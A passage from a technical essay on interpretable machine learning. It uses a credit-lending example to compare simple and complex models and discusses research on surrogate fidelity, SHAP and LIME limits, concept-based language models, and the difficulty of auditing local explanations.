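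With all 39 features, each of the ten models had an AUC of about 0.89. But two features, a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, often result from a heart attack, so they partly reveal the outcome. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the largest difference between any two models. The EBM then scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439, the foundation model TabICL 0.8440 and logistic regression 0.8405. The EBM passed the test against all nine alternatives. The main limitation is that the two foundation models in the study date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

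A lender could follow a similar procedure:

1. **Set a strong complex baseline.** The lender should tune several kinds of model, including boosted trees and a current foundation model, since neither wins on every dataset. It should first remove any feature that it would not know at the time of the decision.
2. **Search with several modern interpretable methods.** They should get as much tuning as the complex models. The lender should also state how large a model its users can follow, or the search may end with a nominally simple model that nobody can read.
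3. **Improve the features.** A ratio of debt to income may let a small model express what an ensemble needs many trees to approximate. Krishnamoorthy's method tries sums, differences and products of pairs of features. It beat every other method, including boosted trees, on datasets where two features were informative together but not separately. The complex models should get the new features too.
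4. **Fix the acceptable accuracy gap.** For a lender that decides 50,000 applications a year, one percentage point of accuracy is 500 decisions. The lender can estimate what those mistakes would cost and weigh that against the benefits of a readable model. The margin of 0.005 in the heart study is not a general standard.
5. **Test the gap on fresh data and on subgroups.** If the lender picks the best of 50 simple models by their scores on one test set, that score will be too high, so the final comparison needs data that played no part in the choice.

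The final test gives a confidence interval for the gap. Suppose the lender can accept a loss of one point. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8 points, the simple model is good enough. If it runs from 1.4 to 2.6, the simple model is not. An interval from 0.5 to 3.5 includes both acceptable and unacceptable losses, so the lender needs more data. This last result does not prove that the lender needs the complex model.

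Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested for changes over time by applying their 2022 models, without refitting, to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey. The AUCs changed by no more than 0.002. At their chosen screening threshold, however, the EBM detected 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. XGBoost had almost the same gap, so the gap was no reason to prefer the complex model. The researchers reduced the EBM's gap to about one point by editing the terms that involved sex and adjusting the baseline for each group. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well for both models. In other applications, a simple model could match a complex one overall but do much worse for a small group, so the lender should test each important group separately.

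If the search fails, the lender has shown that the methods it tried, with the features and size limits it chose, found no simple model within the margin for this population. That is a good reason to use a complex model for now, although a better algorithm or feature might still produce an adequate simple one. Some algorithms can prove more about a narrow class of models. CORELS, for example, can prove that no rule list of the kind it searches fits the training data better, given the yes-or-no conditions and length penalty the analyst chose. The proof doesn't cover other conditions or other kinds of model. The lender should repeat the search when methods or data improve, and publish a record of what it tried so that outsiders can look for gaps.

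### Images and language

Small models on raw images fall far behind neural networks, except on easy collections such as the MNIST digits. Unlike most columns in a table, a pixel means nothing on its own. An additive model on raw pixels has to give each pixel a fixed effect, but a chair can appear anywhere in a photograph, so no particular pixel is evidence of a chair. Similarly, the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, so a short list of keywords can sort messages by topic but cannot answer questions or translate.

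One response is to put a simple model on top of a neural network. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first scores an image for concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and a linear model then predicts the species from those scores. People can follow how the linear model uses the scores, but not how the network produces them.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies a version of this idea to text. The company Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with them. It then trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Most of it is a transformer, the usual type of neural network for language. Before each token is produced, a concept module with 4% of the parameters breaks the transformer's result into a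 sum of concepts. The score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, so this step has no approximation error.

On average, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the benchmark performance of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of interpretability, because the models also differed in how much training they had. For a better test, Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of computing power. The module made the models slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale. However, these experiments were far below the scale of the largest language models, so it is unknown whether the pattern continues.

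Guide Labs uses "interpretable" to mean that users can trace any output to the input tokens, concepts and training data that contributed to it, and can change the output by strengthening or weakening a concept. That is a much weaker requirement than being able to follow the whole computation. Steerling-8B's transformer, which determines how strongly each concept applies, is as hard to follow as any other. The model also includes unknown concepts, which have no human labels, and a residual that captures whatever the concepts miss. An automatic annotator named the known concepts, so a name may not match what the model has learned. If the model summarised a loan application and mentioned fraud, a user could see which concepts raised the score of that word and which parts of the application mattered, but not how the transformer got from those parts to those concepts.

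## Theory: how well a simple model can stand in for a fixed complex one

If the lender cannot find an accurate simple model, it keeps its complex model and needs a surrogate to explain it. The surrogate has to match one particular function, so it cannot benefit from the noise that helps simple models predict real outcomes. How closely it can match that function depends on the features and splits it may use, its maximum size and the number of inputs it has to cover.

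### How deep a surrogate tree must be

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied how deep a decision tree must be to imitate a complex model that makes yes-or-no decisions. The analyst first chooses what kind of question the tree may contain, such as whether a single feature exceeds a threshold. The tree's depth is the largest number of questions it needs for any input. For a given model and a given kind of question, exactly one of these statements is true:

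- For some distribution of inputs, the tree's error stays above a fixed level, however deep the tree is.
- For every distribution, some tree has an error as low as the analyst likes, but no depth limit based on the error alone works for all distributions.
- One depth limit works for every distribution and every error above zero.

The proof assumes that the questions have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that they can divide up in every possible way. Thresholds on single features meet this condition, and so do straight cuts that combine several features. For richer kinds of question, there may be no single depth limit, but the depth never has to grow faster than the logarithm of one divided by the error.

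In the paper's main example, the complex model outputs yes inside a ball, which in two dimensions is a circle, and no outside it. If every question in the tree compares the same coordinate with a threshold, the tree can only cut the plane into parallel strips. Two points in the same strip get the same answer even if one is inside the circle and the other is outside, so the error stays high when the inputs consist of such pairs. If the tree can make straight cuts in any direction, it can divide the plane into small polygons and reach any accuracy. But the closer the inputs are to the circle's edge, the more polygons Bressan and colleagues expect the tree to need.

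The problem disappears if no inputs fall in a ring just outside the circle, called a margin. A polygon that encloses the circle and stays within the ring then separates yes from no perfectly, and the tree only has to check the polygon's sides. The polygon needs eight sides if the ring's width is a tenth of the circle's radius, and 23 if it is a hundredth.

Bressan and colleagues rule out other possibilities, such as a depth limit that has to rise steadily as the permitted error falls. They consider whether trees of some fixed depth can always do a little better than guessing, for example by agreeing with the complex model on 60% of inputs under every distribution. If they can, a majority vote among a fixed number of these trees agrees with the model on any finite set of inputs. One can merge the voting trees into a single tree, also of fixed depth, by attaching a copy of the next tree to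 every leaf. If no fixed depth always beats guessing, one can mix the hardest distributions into a single distribution under which any proposed depth limit fails.

Even when one depth limit works for every distribution, the tree can be far too deep to read. For example, a lender's ensemble of 300 boosted trees, each with three levels, contains a finite number of threshold questions, so merging its trees in the same way gives a single tree that reproduces the ensemble exactly, whatever the distribution. That tree could have as many as 900 levels.

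A tree's features can matter more than its depth. Suppose a neural network refuses applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of their income. On a chart of debt against income, the network's boundary is a sloping line, and a tree that splits on one feature at a time can only approximate it with a staircase. If incomes are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, and debts evenly from $0 to $40,000 at every income, a staircase with n steps disagrees with the network on 1/(4n) of applicants. With 25 steps, the error is 1% and the tree is six levels deep. But if applicants learn of the rule and borrow right up to the limit, the network accepts them all and the same tree refuses about half. No fixed depth prevents this, because applicants could always be closer to the line. If the analyst adds the ratio of debt to income as a feature, a tree with a single split reproduces the network exactly.

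Bressan and colleagues do not address how much data and computation it takes to find a good tree. They also do not calculate the depth needed for any particular model, so a lender that wants to know whether five levels are enough still has to fit a tree and test it. Even a tree of moderate depth may be unreadable, since 20 levels can produce more than a million leaves.

### Covering fewer inputs

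A lender that cannot find a readable global surrogate can use one that covers fewer inputs. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, the region of inputs that the surrogate describes. As the region shrinks, a surrogate of the same complexity can usually reach higher fidelity, or a simpler one can reach the same fidelity. A surrogate that covers a single input can match the model perfectly, but it is nearly useless.

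Changing the range that a surrogate covers can also reverse the explanation. Suppose a model's predicted risk of default depends only on how much of a credit line the applicant uses. The risk falls linearly from 30% at no use to 10% at 20% use, perhaps because some borrowing gives evidence of repayment, then rises linearly to 50% at full use. For an applicant who uses 10% of the line, a linear surrogate covering 0% to 20% use fits perfectly and has a slope of −1, so each extra percentage point of use lowers the predicted risk by one point. If applicants are spread evenly from 0% to 100% use, the best-fitting line over the whole range has a slope of about +0.34. A loan officer would therefore advise this applicant to borrow a little more based on the local surrogate, but to borrow less based on the global one.

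Poyiadzi and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in an experiment. They trained a neural network to separate two artificial groups of points shaped like half-moons and chose one input to explain. For each of four circle sizes, they sampled 2,000 points from a circle around that input, labelled them with the network and fitted a logistic regression. The first feature's coefficient was positive for the largest circle and negative for the smaller ones. Fidelity rose as the circle shrank, though both fidelity and the coefficients changed little between the two smallest circles. On a diabetes dataset, linear surrogates generally reached higher fidelity with fewer features in smaller regions.

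They recommend fitting surrogates over regions of several sizes, not just one default, and refitting each on new samples to see how much the coefficients vary. If a coefficient keeps the same sign from a small region to a large one, the explanation is safer to generalise. However, they measure coverage by the circle's radius, and a wide circle may contain very few real applicants. High fidelity inside it could then mostly reflect how well the surrogate matches the model on combinations of features that never occur.

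The size and shape of the region often depend on which explanation method the analyst picks. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP (a common way to estimate SHAP values), all fit a linear model to the complex model around one input. The methods differ in how they generate altered inputs and in whether they match the complex model's outputs or its slopes. Two methods can therefore disagree about the same prediction even when both are working as intended.

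Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one region, its worst error in some other region is at least d. In the credit-line example, d is 12 points, achieved by a straight line that predicts risk rising from 18% to 38%. The local surrogate is exact for applicants who use up to 20% of their credit line, but at full use it predicts a risk of −70% when the model predicts 50%.

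The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It rules out an explanation that is best for all purposes, but it places no limit on fidelity in the region the analyst chose, and the region where an explanation fails may be one that nobody cares about. An explanation is incomplete without a stated region, just as a fidelity score is incomplete without a stated set of inputs.

The theorem rules nothing out when d is zero, that is, when the complex model belongs to the simple class. Han and colleagues use this case to choose between methods, because a good method should recover a linear model exactly. They also note that, as far as they know, implementations of LIME do not hold back any altered inputs for testing, so the linear model can overfit the few it was given.

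### What feature attributions leave open

People often use SHAP values to infer what would happen if a feature changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. They prove that such inferences are unreliable in general, and the credit-line example shows why.

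At 10% use, the model predicts a 20% risk, while its average prediction over all applicants is 28%. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the two, and there is only one feature, so its value is −8 points. A second model, the straight line that rises from 18% to 38%, has the same prediction at 10% use and the same average, so its SHAP value is also −8 points. But in the second model more borrowing raises the risk, whereas in the first it lowers the risk until the applicant reaches 20% use. The SHAP value therefore can't show whether to advise the applicant to borrow more or less.

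A SHAP value of zero can also mislead. The first model predicts the average risk, 28%, for an applicant who uses 2% of the line, so the SHAP value for use is zero. Yet each extra percentage point of use would lower the applicant's predicted risk by one percentage point.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method divides the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction among the features. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the value it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

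Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a statistical test. For example, someone may want to know whether a model's predicted risk rises or falls with borrowing near a given applicant. The test's specificity is how often it correctly concludes "rises", and its sensitivity is how often it correctly concludes "falls", each measured on the least favourable model. Someone who ignored the attribution and answered "falls" at random with probability p would have specificity 1 − p and sensitivity p, which sum to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no test based only on a complete and linear attribution can achieve a higher sum.

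The proof requires a class of models that can behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The proof also requires some of the comparison cases to lie outside the applicant's neighbourhood, which is nearly always true. Relying on these distant cases is what causes the errors. A gradient, the slope of the model at one point, gives the right answer for a tiny change, whereas SHAP can be wrong even then.

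The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so SHAP may still work well on many ordinary ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures outside the worst case, in calculations averaged over random polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. Amoukou and Brunel (2025) similarly report in *Regional Explanations* that SHAP and LIME can miss locally important features even when the features are independent and the computation is exact.

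Simple models can have this problem too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail for some extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also shows that attributions to whole groups of features can succeed where those to single features fail. If missed payments and a nearly exhausted credit line matter mainly in combination, a lender may do better to report one contribution for the pair.

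Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of deciding exactly what the user needs to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. A lender that wants to advise the applicant at 10% use can calculate the predicted risk at 0%, 5%, 15% and 20%. The results are exact for those inputs and show that more borrowing would lower the predicted risk. This requires access to the model, which the lender has but the applicant usually lacks.

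### When an explanation narrows down the model

An applicant who receives only a prediction and an explanation may want to know what they imply about other cases, such as the same application a year later. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines precisely when an explanation helps with this. The applicant starts with a class of functions that they think could be the model, such as all decision trees with at most five levels. They can discard every function that would have made a different prediction, and once they see the explanation, they can also discard every function that would have had a different explanation.

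An explanation is informative if the set of functions consistent with it is less complex than the set was before. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Calculating it involves drawing n random inputs x₁ to xₙ, giving each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finding the highest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) for any function f in the set. The complexity is the average of this maximum over many repetitions. If the functions consistent with the explanation can fit random labels just as well as the original set, the explanation has not restricted what the model might do elsewhere.

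An explanation needs to rule out more than a few functions. The slope of a decision tree's output is zero almost everywhere because the output is constant within each leaf, so learning that the slope is zero for this applicant rules out only the trees that split at exactly that point. Repeating the prediction as an explanation rules out no functions, although it is perfectly faithful to the model.

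Günther and colleagues proved results for four kinds of explanation: gradients, SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that describes a group of similar cases, together with the share of that group that gets the same decision, called its precision. A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
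| Gradient | The model could be any smooth function | The slopes are limited in size and in how fast they change |
| SHAP values | The model could be a tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | The rule has exceptions and the model could be a tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A smaller change might also reverse the decision, and the model could be a tree of any depth or any smooth function | The tree has a known maximum depth, or no smaller change reverses the decision |

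A gradient fails because it describes the model at a single point. Take a neural network that predicts a 20% risk for an applicant at 10% use, with a slope of −1. If the network could be any smooth function, its output could turn sharply upwards at 10.1% use. Limiting the size of the slope does not prevent that, because the slope could still change abruptly. But suppose the lender also guarantees that the slope changes by at most 0.1 for each point of use. At 15% use, the prediction must then be within 1.25 points of the 15% that the slope implies. At 30% use, it could be up to 20 points from what the slope implies, so the gradient helps little there. Instead of guaranteeing this for the whole model, the lender could limit the size of the slopes everywhere and guarantee that they change slowly only within a stated distance of the applicant.

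SHAP fails less obviously, because it takes account of the model's behaviour far from the applicant. Its exact values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A sufficiently deep tree can put other applicants in tiny leaves that avoid all of those inputs, so it can assign any decisions to any finite list of other applicants without changing this applicant's SHAP values.

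The same argument applies to additive models with unlimited trees for their curves, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to these models correctly. An applicant given such an explanation knows exactly how the model added up their score, but cannot predict how the score would change if their income rose by $1,000. Günther and colleagues treat this as a failure, but the correct contributions may be what an applicant needs from a refusal letter.

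Anchors give a different reason to doubt the definition. Suppose an anchor is the rule that the lender refuses 97% of applicants who have missed two payments and use over 90% of their credit line. If the model could be a tree of any depth, this rule counts as uninformative under the definition, because the 3% of exceptions could include any finite list of people. But the next applicant from this group has a 97% chance of refusal, however complicated the model is. Günther and colleagues conclude that one cannot deduce "any tangible information" from local explanations of complex models without extra guarantees. That conclusion is too strong for an explanation with a reliable error rate over a stated group.

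Conversely, an explanation can be "informative" under the definition and still reveal very little. A tree with at most 20 levels has up to 1,048,576 leaves. Fitting the original prediction uses one leaf, and fitting a counterfactual uses one more. That one extra leaf is enough to make the counterfactual informative, because the definition does not measure how much the complexity falls. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the next step is to measure the amount of information.

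However, their negative results hold even if the provider is honest and calculates the explanations perfectly, and a large collection of uninformative explanations is still uninformative. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) keep the conclusion that popular methods are uninformative about complex models. As a practical remedy, they propose that the provider attach a card to each explanation describing its robustness and validity and what the recipient can conclude from it. The paper includes examples for SHAP and counterfactuals. Such a card helps only if the provider can support the card's claims, for example by showing that an explanation holds throughout a stated region.

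An explanation is much more useful when the recipient already knows that the model is simple. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who wants to know whether a hidden model uses a particular feature, such as an applicant's postcode. If the auditor knows that the model is a linear classifier, one query is enough. The auditor submits any application and asks for the nearest one with a different decision. Each feature differs between the two applications in proportion to its weight in the classifier, so if the postcode is the same in both, its weight is zero and the model does not use it. Without explanations, the number of queries needed to learn the classifier grows with the number of features.

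Other explanations helped less. In the worst case, anchors gave the auditor of a linear classifier no more information than the decisions alone, although typical anchors substantially reduced the number of queries in experiments. For a decision tree, Yadav and colleagues use the path of questions behind each decision, and the auditor may need about as many queries as the tree has nodes. These methods also assume that the provider answers truthfully. The explanations work best for linear classifiers and small trees, where they are least needed because a lender could publish the model itself if secrecy were not a concern.

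### Checking explanations from outside

A lender that says it refuses 97% of similar applicants controls both the model and the explanation software, so a regulator or a group of applicants may want to check the claim independently. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data an outsider would need to do so.

They define a local explanation of a yes-or-no model as a region around an input together with a simple classifier for that region. An anchor's region is a box, and its classifier gives everyone in the box the same decision. A gradient implies a linear classifier within a small ball. Three quantities then describe a set of explanations:

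- **Local loss** is the share of cases in an explanation's region on which its classifier disagrees with the complex model. It equals one minus the explanation's fidelity in that region.
- **Explainability loss** is the share of all cases whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses. With γ at 0.1, an explainability loss of 5% means that 5% of applicants have explanations that are wrong for at least a tenth of their regions.
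- **Locality** is the share of all cases that fall in the smallest region of any explanation. A low locality means that at least some explanations cover very few people.

The auditor tries to estimate the explainability loss from a random sample of applications, each with the lender's decision and explanation. The auditor cannot run the model on new inputs or look inside it.

To check the explanation for one applicant, the auditor needs to see decisions about other applicants in the same region. If the region contains one applicant in 10,000, a sample of 20,000 decisions will include about two from the region. With so few, the auditor could easily fail to detect a false claim that the lender refuses 97% of applicants there. To see 100 applicants from the region, the auditor would need a sample of about a million decisions.

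An auditor might hope to get around this by combining weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that this does not work in general. Let λ be the locality and ε the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, one for the threshold γ and one for the final estimate. Whatever procedure the auditor uses, there is some model and some set of anchor-like explanations for which it gives a wrong answer at least a third of the time, unless the sample is larger than about

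c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. The proof uses a family of models and hides the difference between good and bad explanations so well that a handful of cases from a region gives no clue about which model is in use. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1 and the required sample grows roughly as 1/λ.

They also give a procedure that always works if the sample is large enough. The auditor divides the data in two and uses one half to check the explanations in the other. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this needs a sample of about 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²), where ε₁ is the tolerance for the threshold and ε₂ is the tolerance for the estimate. The required sample again grows as 1/λ, so locality largely determines whether an audit is feasible. But locality depends on the smallest region, so a few tiny regions could make it very low even if most explanations cover many people. An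 auditor who only needed to check most of the explanations might need less data.

Regions can be extremely small when a model has many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the inputs are split equally among three concentric spheres of slightly different sizes. The model's output is positive on the inner and outer spheres and negative on the middle one. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that covers a ball around the point either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. This is because the spheres curve too much within a large ball for a flat boundary to fit, and a small ball contains almost no data.

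With 20 features, 3^(1−d) is about one in a billion. Even an auditor with a record of every loan application ever made would be unlikely to find a second case in a region that small. An explanation that covers a larger region is wrong on at least a sixth of it, while a classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on a third of all the data.

The example is artificial, since real credit records do not lie on spheres. Their features are often correlated, so many more applicants can be close to one another than the number of features suggests. The difficulty also arises partly because the explanation must be linear in the original features. If the analyst adds distance from the centre as a feature, two thresholds on it describe the model perfectly for all inputs, much as the debt-to-income ratio did for the neural network. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that anchors can be useful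 and can be audited on tables with few features, but that explanations of images usually cover far too little of the data.

This framework does not cover SHAP. SHAP values do not come with a region or a local classifier, so an auditor has no local loss to estimate. This does not make SHAP any easier to trust, because an outsider with only decisions and SHAP values has no prediction to compare with the data unless the lender adds a claim about other cases.

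Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see greater access to the model as the only way forward. An auditor who can run the model can generate a few hundred inputs inside the region and compare the model's decisions with the explanation, rather than wait for rare applicants to turn up. The inputs have to resemble real applicants, which is hard to ensure in a region that contains so few. The lender can run the same test on its own model, so it is still responsible for measuring its explanations' errors despite the bounds on outside audits.

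A global surrogate is much easier for an outside auditor to check. Its region contains every applicant, so its locality is 1 and the auditor can use every decision in the sample. With 400 random decisions, the auditor can estimate its fidelity to within about five percentage points, whether the model has 20 features or 2,000. But a readable global surrogate may have low fidelity, and a lender that switches to local explanations to improve the fit also makes its explanations harder for anyone else to verify.

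## Measurement: estimating the error of a surrogate

A lender can measure its surrogate's fidelity by running the surrogate and the complex model on the same applications and comparing the outputs. Measuring the model's accuracy takes longer because the lender has to wait to see who repays, and it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. The fidelity result, however, depends on how the lender counts disagreements and which applications it uses.

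### The formulas

For yes-or-no decisions, let f be the complex model, g the surrogate and x₁ to xₙ the inputs. Then

fidelity = (number of inputs for which g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n

and the approximation error is one minus the fidelity. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, use a more general definition, which averages any measure of how well g(xᵢ) matches f(xᵢ). They also score surrogates by AUC, treating the complex model's decisions as the true labels.

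For numerical outputs, such as predicted risks, two measures are common:

RMSE = √((1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²)

R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the average of the complex model's outputs. RMSE, the root mean square error, has the same units as the predictions. R² is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always predicting f̄, and negative for one that does worse. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) uses R² to measure how closely a linear surrogate matches a neural network.

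R² depends on how much the predictions vary. If an ensemble's predicted risks have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a surrogate with an R² of 0.92 has an RMSE of about 4.2 points. Among applicants whose predicted risks have a standard deviation of 6 points, the same RMSE gives an R² of 0.50.

RMSE can also hide important differences. A surrogate that is 4 points off for everyone has an RMSE of 4 points, and so does one that is exact for 96% of applicants and 20 points off for the rest. To distinguish them, the lender can report the share of cases in which the surrogate is within a set tolerance. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses such a measure for sets of local surrogates, counting a case as covered if at least one surrogate in the set is within the tolerance. It reports that, on many problems, about five local surrogates could replace hundreds and still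 match the complex model closely. But the measure is based on the best surrogate for each case, chosen by comparing the surrogates' outputs with the model's, so it overstates how well someone without the model's output could do.

### Which inputs to use

The safest way to start is to test the surrogate on a random sample of real applications that were not used to fit or choose it. A local surrogate rarely has enough real cases near the input it explains, so analysts usually test it on artificial ones. The measured error then depends on how far those cases are from that input.

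Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) measured this error in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, using 50,000 artificial inputs per neighbourhood. For a neural network that classified wines, LIME's RMSE was 0.064 in the narrowest neighbourhood, 0.499 at LIME's default width and 0.811 in the widest. The outputs were probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have had an RMSE of at most 0.5. LIME probably did so badly because it fits its linear model to inputs from across the whole feature space, weighted by distance, while the test inputs were drawn evenly from all directions around the case.

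Shrestha and colleagues' method, which fits a line with bends, had an RMSE of 0.202 at the default width. Across all their tests, its RMSE was on average 65% lower than LIME's. However, the test inputs came from the same sampling scheme as the new method's training data, which gave that method an advantage. None of these figures measures how well either method matches the network on real wines.

Fidelity can also change after deployment, when different people apply. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices in areas with middling incomes, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's fidelity (R²) was about 0.65 on areas like those in the training data, but only 0.29 on the tenth of areas with the lowest incomes. It was also about 0.65 on the tenth with the highest incomes, but the network was much less accurate there, which monitoring fidelity alone would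 not have revealed. The surrogate's typical error in predicting real prices was 38% larger than the network's in the middle range and 9% smaller in the highest-income tenth.

### How a high score can mislead

Suppose a model refuses 5% of applicants. A surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it on the other 95%, so its fidelity is 95%, although it explains no refusals. The lender can detect this by measuring agreement separately for the applicants the model refuses (0% here) and those it approves (100%). Poyiadzi and colleagues report fidelity this way, as a true-positive rate and a true-negative rate.

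An overall fidelity score can hide a poor fit for one group. If a surrogate matches the model on every applicant in a group that makes up 90% of cases, but does no better than a coin toss on the remaining 10%, matching the model on only half of them, its overall fidelity is still 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%.

The precision of the estimate also depends on the size of the test sample. If the surrogate and the model disagree on 30 of 300 held-out applications, the estimated error is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 14%. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no disagreements about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so finding none would not prove a perfect match. After n cases without a disagreement, the lender can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n.

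A random sample of 300 applications from a lender that refuses 5% contains about 15 refusals. Even if the surrogate matches all 15, its error on refusals could be as high as 18%. To lower that limit to 1%, the lender would need about 300 refusals, which would take about 6,000 randomly chosen applications. Since it already knows every decision, it could instead select refused applications directly from its records.

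### When a tenth of the explanations are wrong

Rudin argues that if a tenth of a surrogate's explanations are wrong, one cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the complex model either. The strength of this argument depends on whether the user can tell which tenth is wrong and on how much harm a mistake would do.

A lender explaining a decision it has already made can detect many of the surrogate's errors by running the surrogate on the same application. If the surrogate approves someone whom the ensemble refused, its rules do not explain the refusal, and the lender can withhold that explanation and look for another. This check catches every case where the two models disagree, but it can miss cases where they reach the same decision for different reasons.

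Anyone who uses the surrogate in place of the model cannot make this check. A mortgage broker who relies on the surrogate's rules to predict whether clients will get a loan will be wrong about one client in ten, and will not know which one. An applicant who uses the rules to decide which debt to pay off has the same problem, and may spend a year paying off the wrong one. But a developer looking for faults in the ensemble can easily tolerate one false lead in ten. So even if nobody can identify the errors, 90% fidelity is high enough for some uses, though too low for others.

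The inference from distrusting the explanations to distrusting the model is weaker. The lender can test the ensemble's accuracy on past loans without explaining it, so a bad explanation does not change the results. But without a good explanation, the lender loses a way to find problems that the test cannot reveal, such as reliance on a feature that will soon stop predicting defaults.

Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. That would remove some of the difficulty, because people expect a summary to have exceptions. A summary that is right 90% of the time may describe a lender's general policy well, but a refused applicant needs to know what happened in their own case.

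Perfect surrogates exist for some models, although Rudin argues that every surrogate must be wrong on some inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that require the surrogate to match the complex model on every input, not just on a test sample. One of them, "born-again trees", finds the smallest tree that exactly reproduces a tree ensemble. The search is NP-hard, and the smallest tree may still be too big to read. If it is readable, the lender can use it in place of the ensemble.

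### Whether the surrogate could replace the model

A surrogate does not have to be perfect to replace the complex model. It can be wrong about an outcome only if the complex model is also wrong or the two disagree, so

surrogate's error ≤ complex model's error + rate of disagreement.

If the ensemble is wrong about 10% of borrowers and the surrogate disagrees with it on 0.3%, the surrogate is wrong about at most 10.3%. A lender that can accept an error rate up to 0.3 percentage points higher should deploy the surrogate. Users can then follow the whole computation behind each decision, and there is no approximation error left to measure. This substitution test weakens any defense of a complex model that relies on a very close surrogate.

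But a surrogate can agree closely with a complex model and still lose all of its advantage in accuracy. Suppose the ensemble is wrong on 10% of cases, the best possible simple model is wrong on 13%, and the surrogate disagrees with the ensemble on 3%. By the inequality, the surrogate is wrong on at most 13%. Because it is also a simple model, it must be wrong on at least 13%, and therefore on exactly 13%. This is possible only if the ensemble is right in every disagreement. The surrogate therefore misdescribes the ensemble on the cases that make the ensemble more accurate than the best simple model.

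For a given difference in error rates, the ensemble's net advantage is a smaller share of the disagreements when the surrogate disagrees with it more often. Let d be the rate of disagreement and a the surrogate's error rate minus the ensemble's. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ensemble is right and the surrogate wrong in (d + a)/2 of cases, and the reverse holds in (d − a)/2. With 9% disagreement and a 3-point difference, those shares are 6% and 3%. The lender can check these shares on loans it has made, but not on applicants it refused, whose outcomes it never sees.

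It also follows that d cannot be smaller than a. If a lender reports an accuracy gap of 3 points and a simple surrogate with 99% fidelity on the same cases, either a measurement is wrong or the surrogate is more accurate than any simple model the lender's search found. The second explanation is quite possible, because in Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease experiment, the tree extracted from the network was more accurate than the tree learned directly from the records. A lender should therefore consider surrogates when it searches for an accurate simple model.

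Eshbaugh found a real example of a surrogate that closely matches a complex model but loses its advantage over a simple one. On medical insurance data, a neural network predicted costs with an R² of 0.87, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78. A linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67, worse than the linear model fitted directly.

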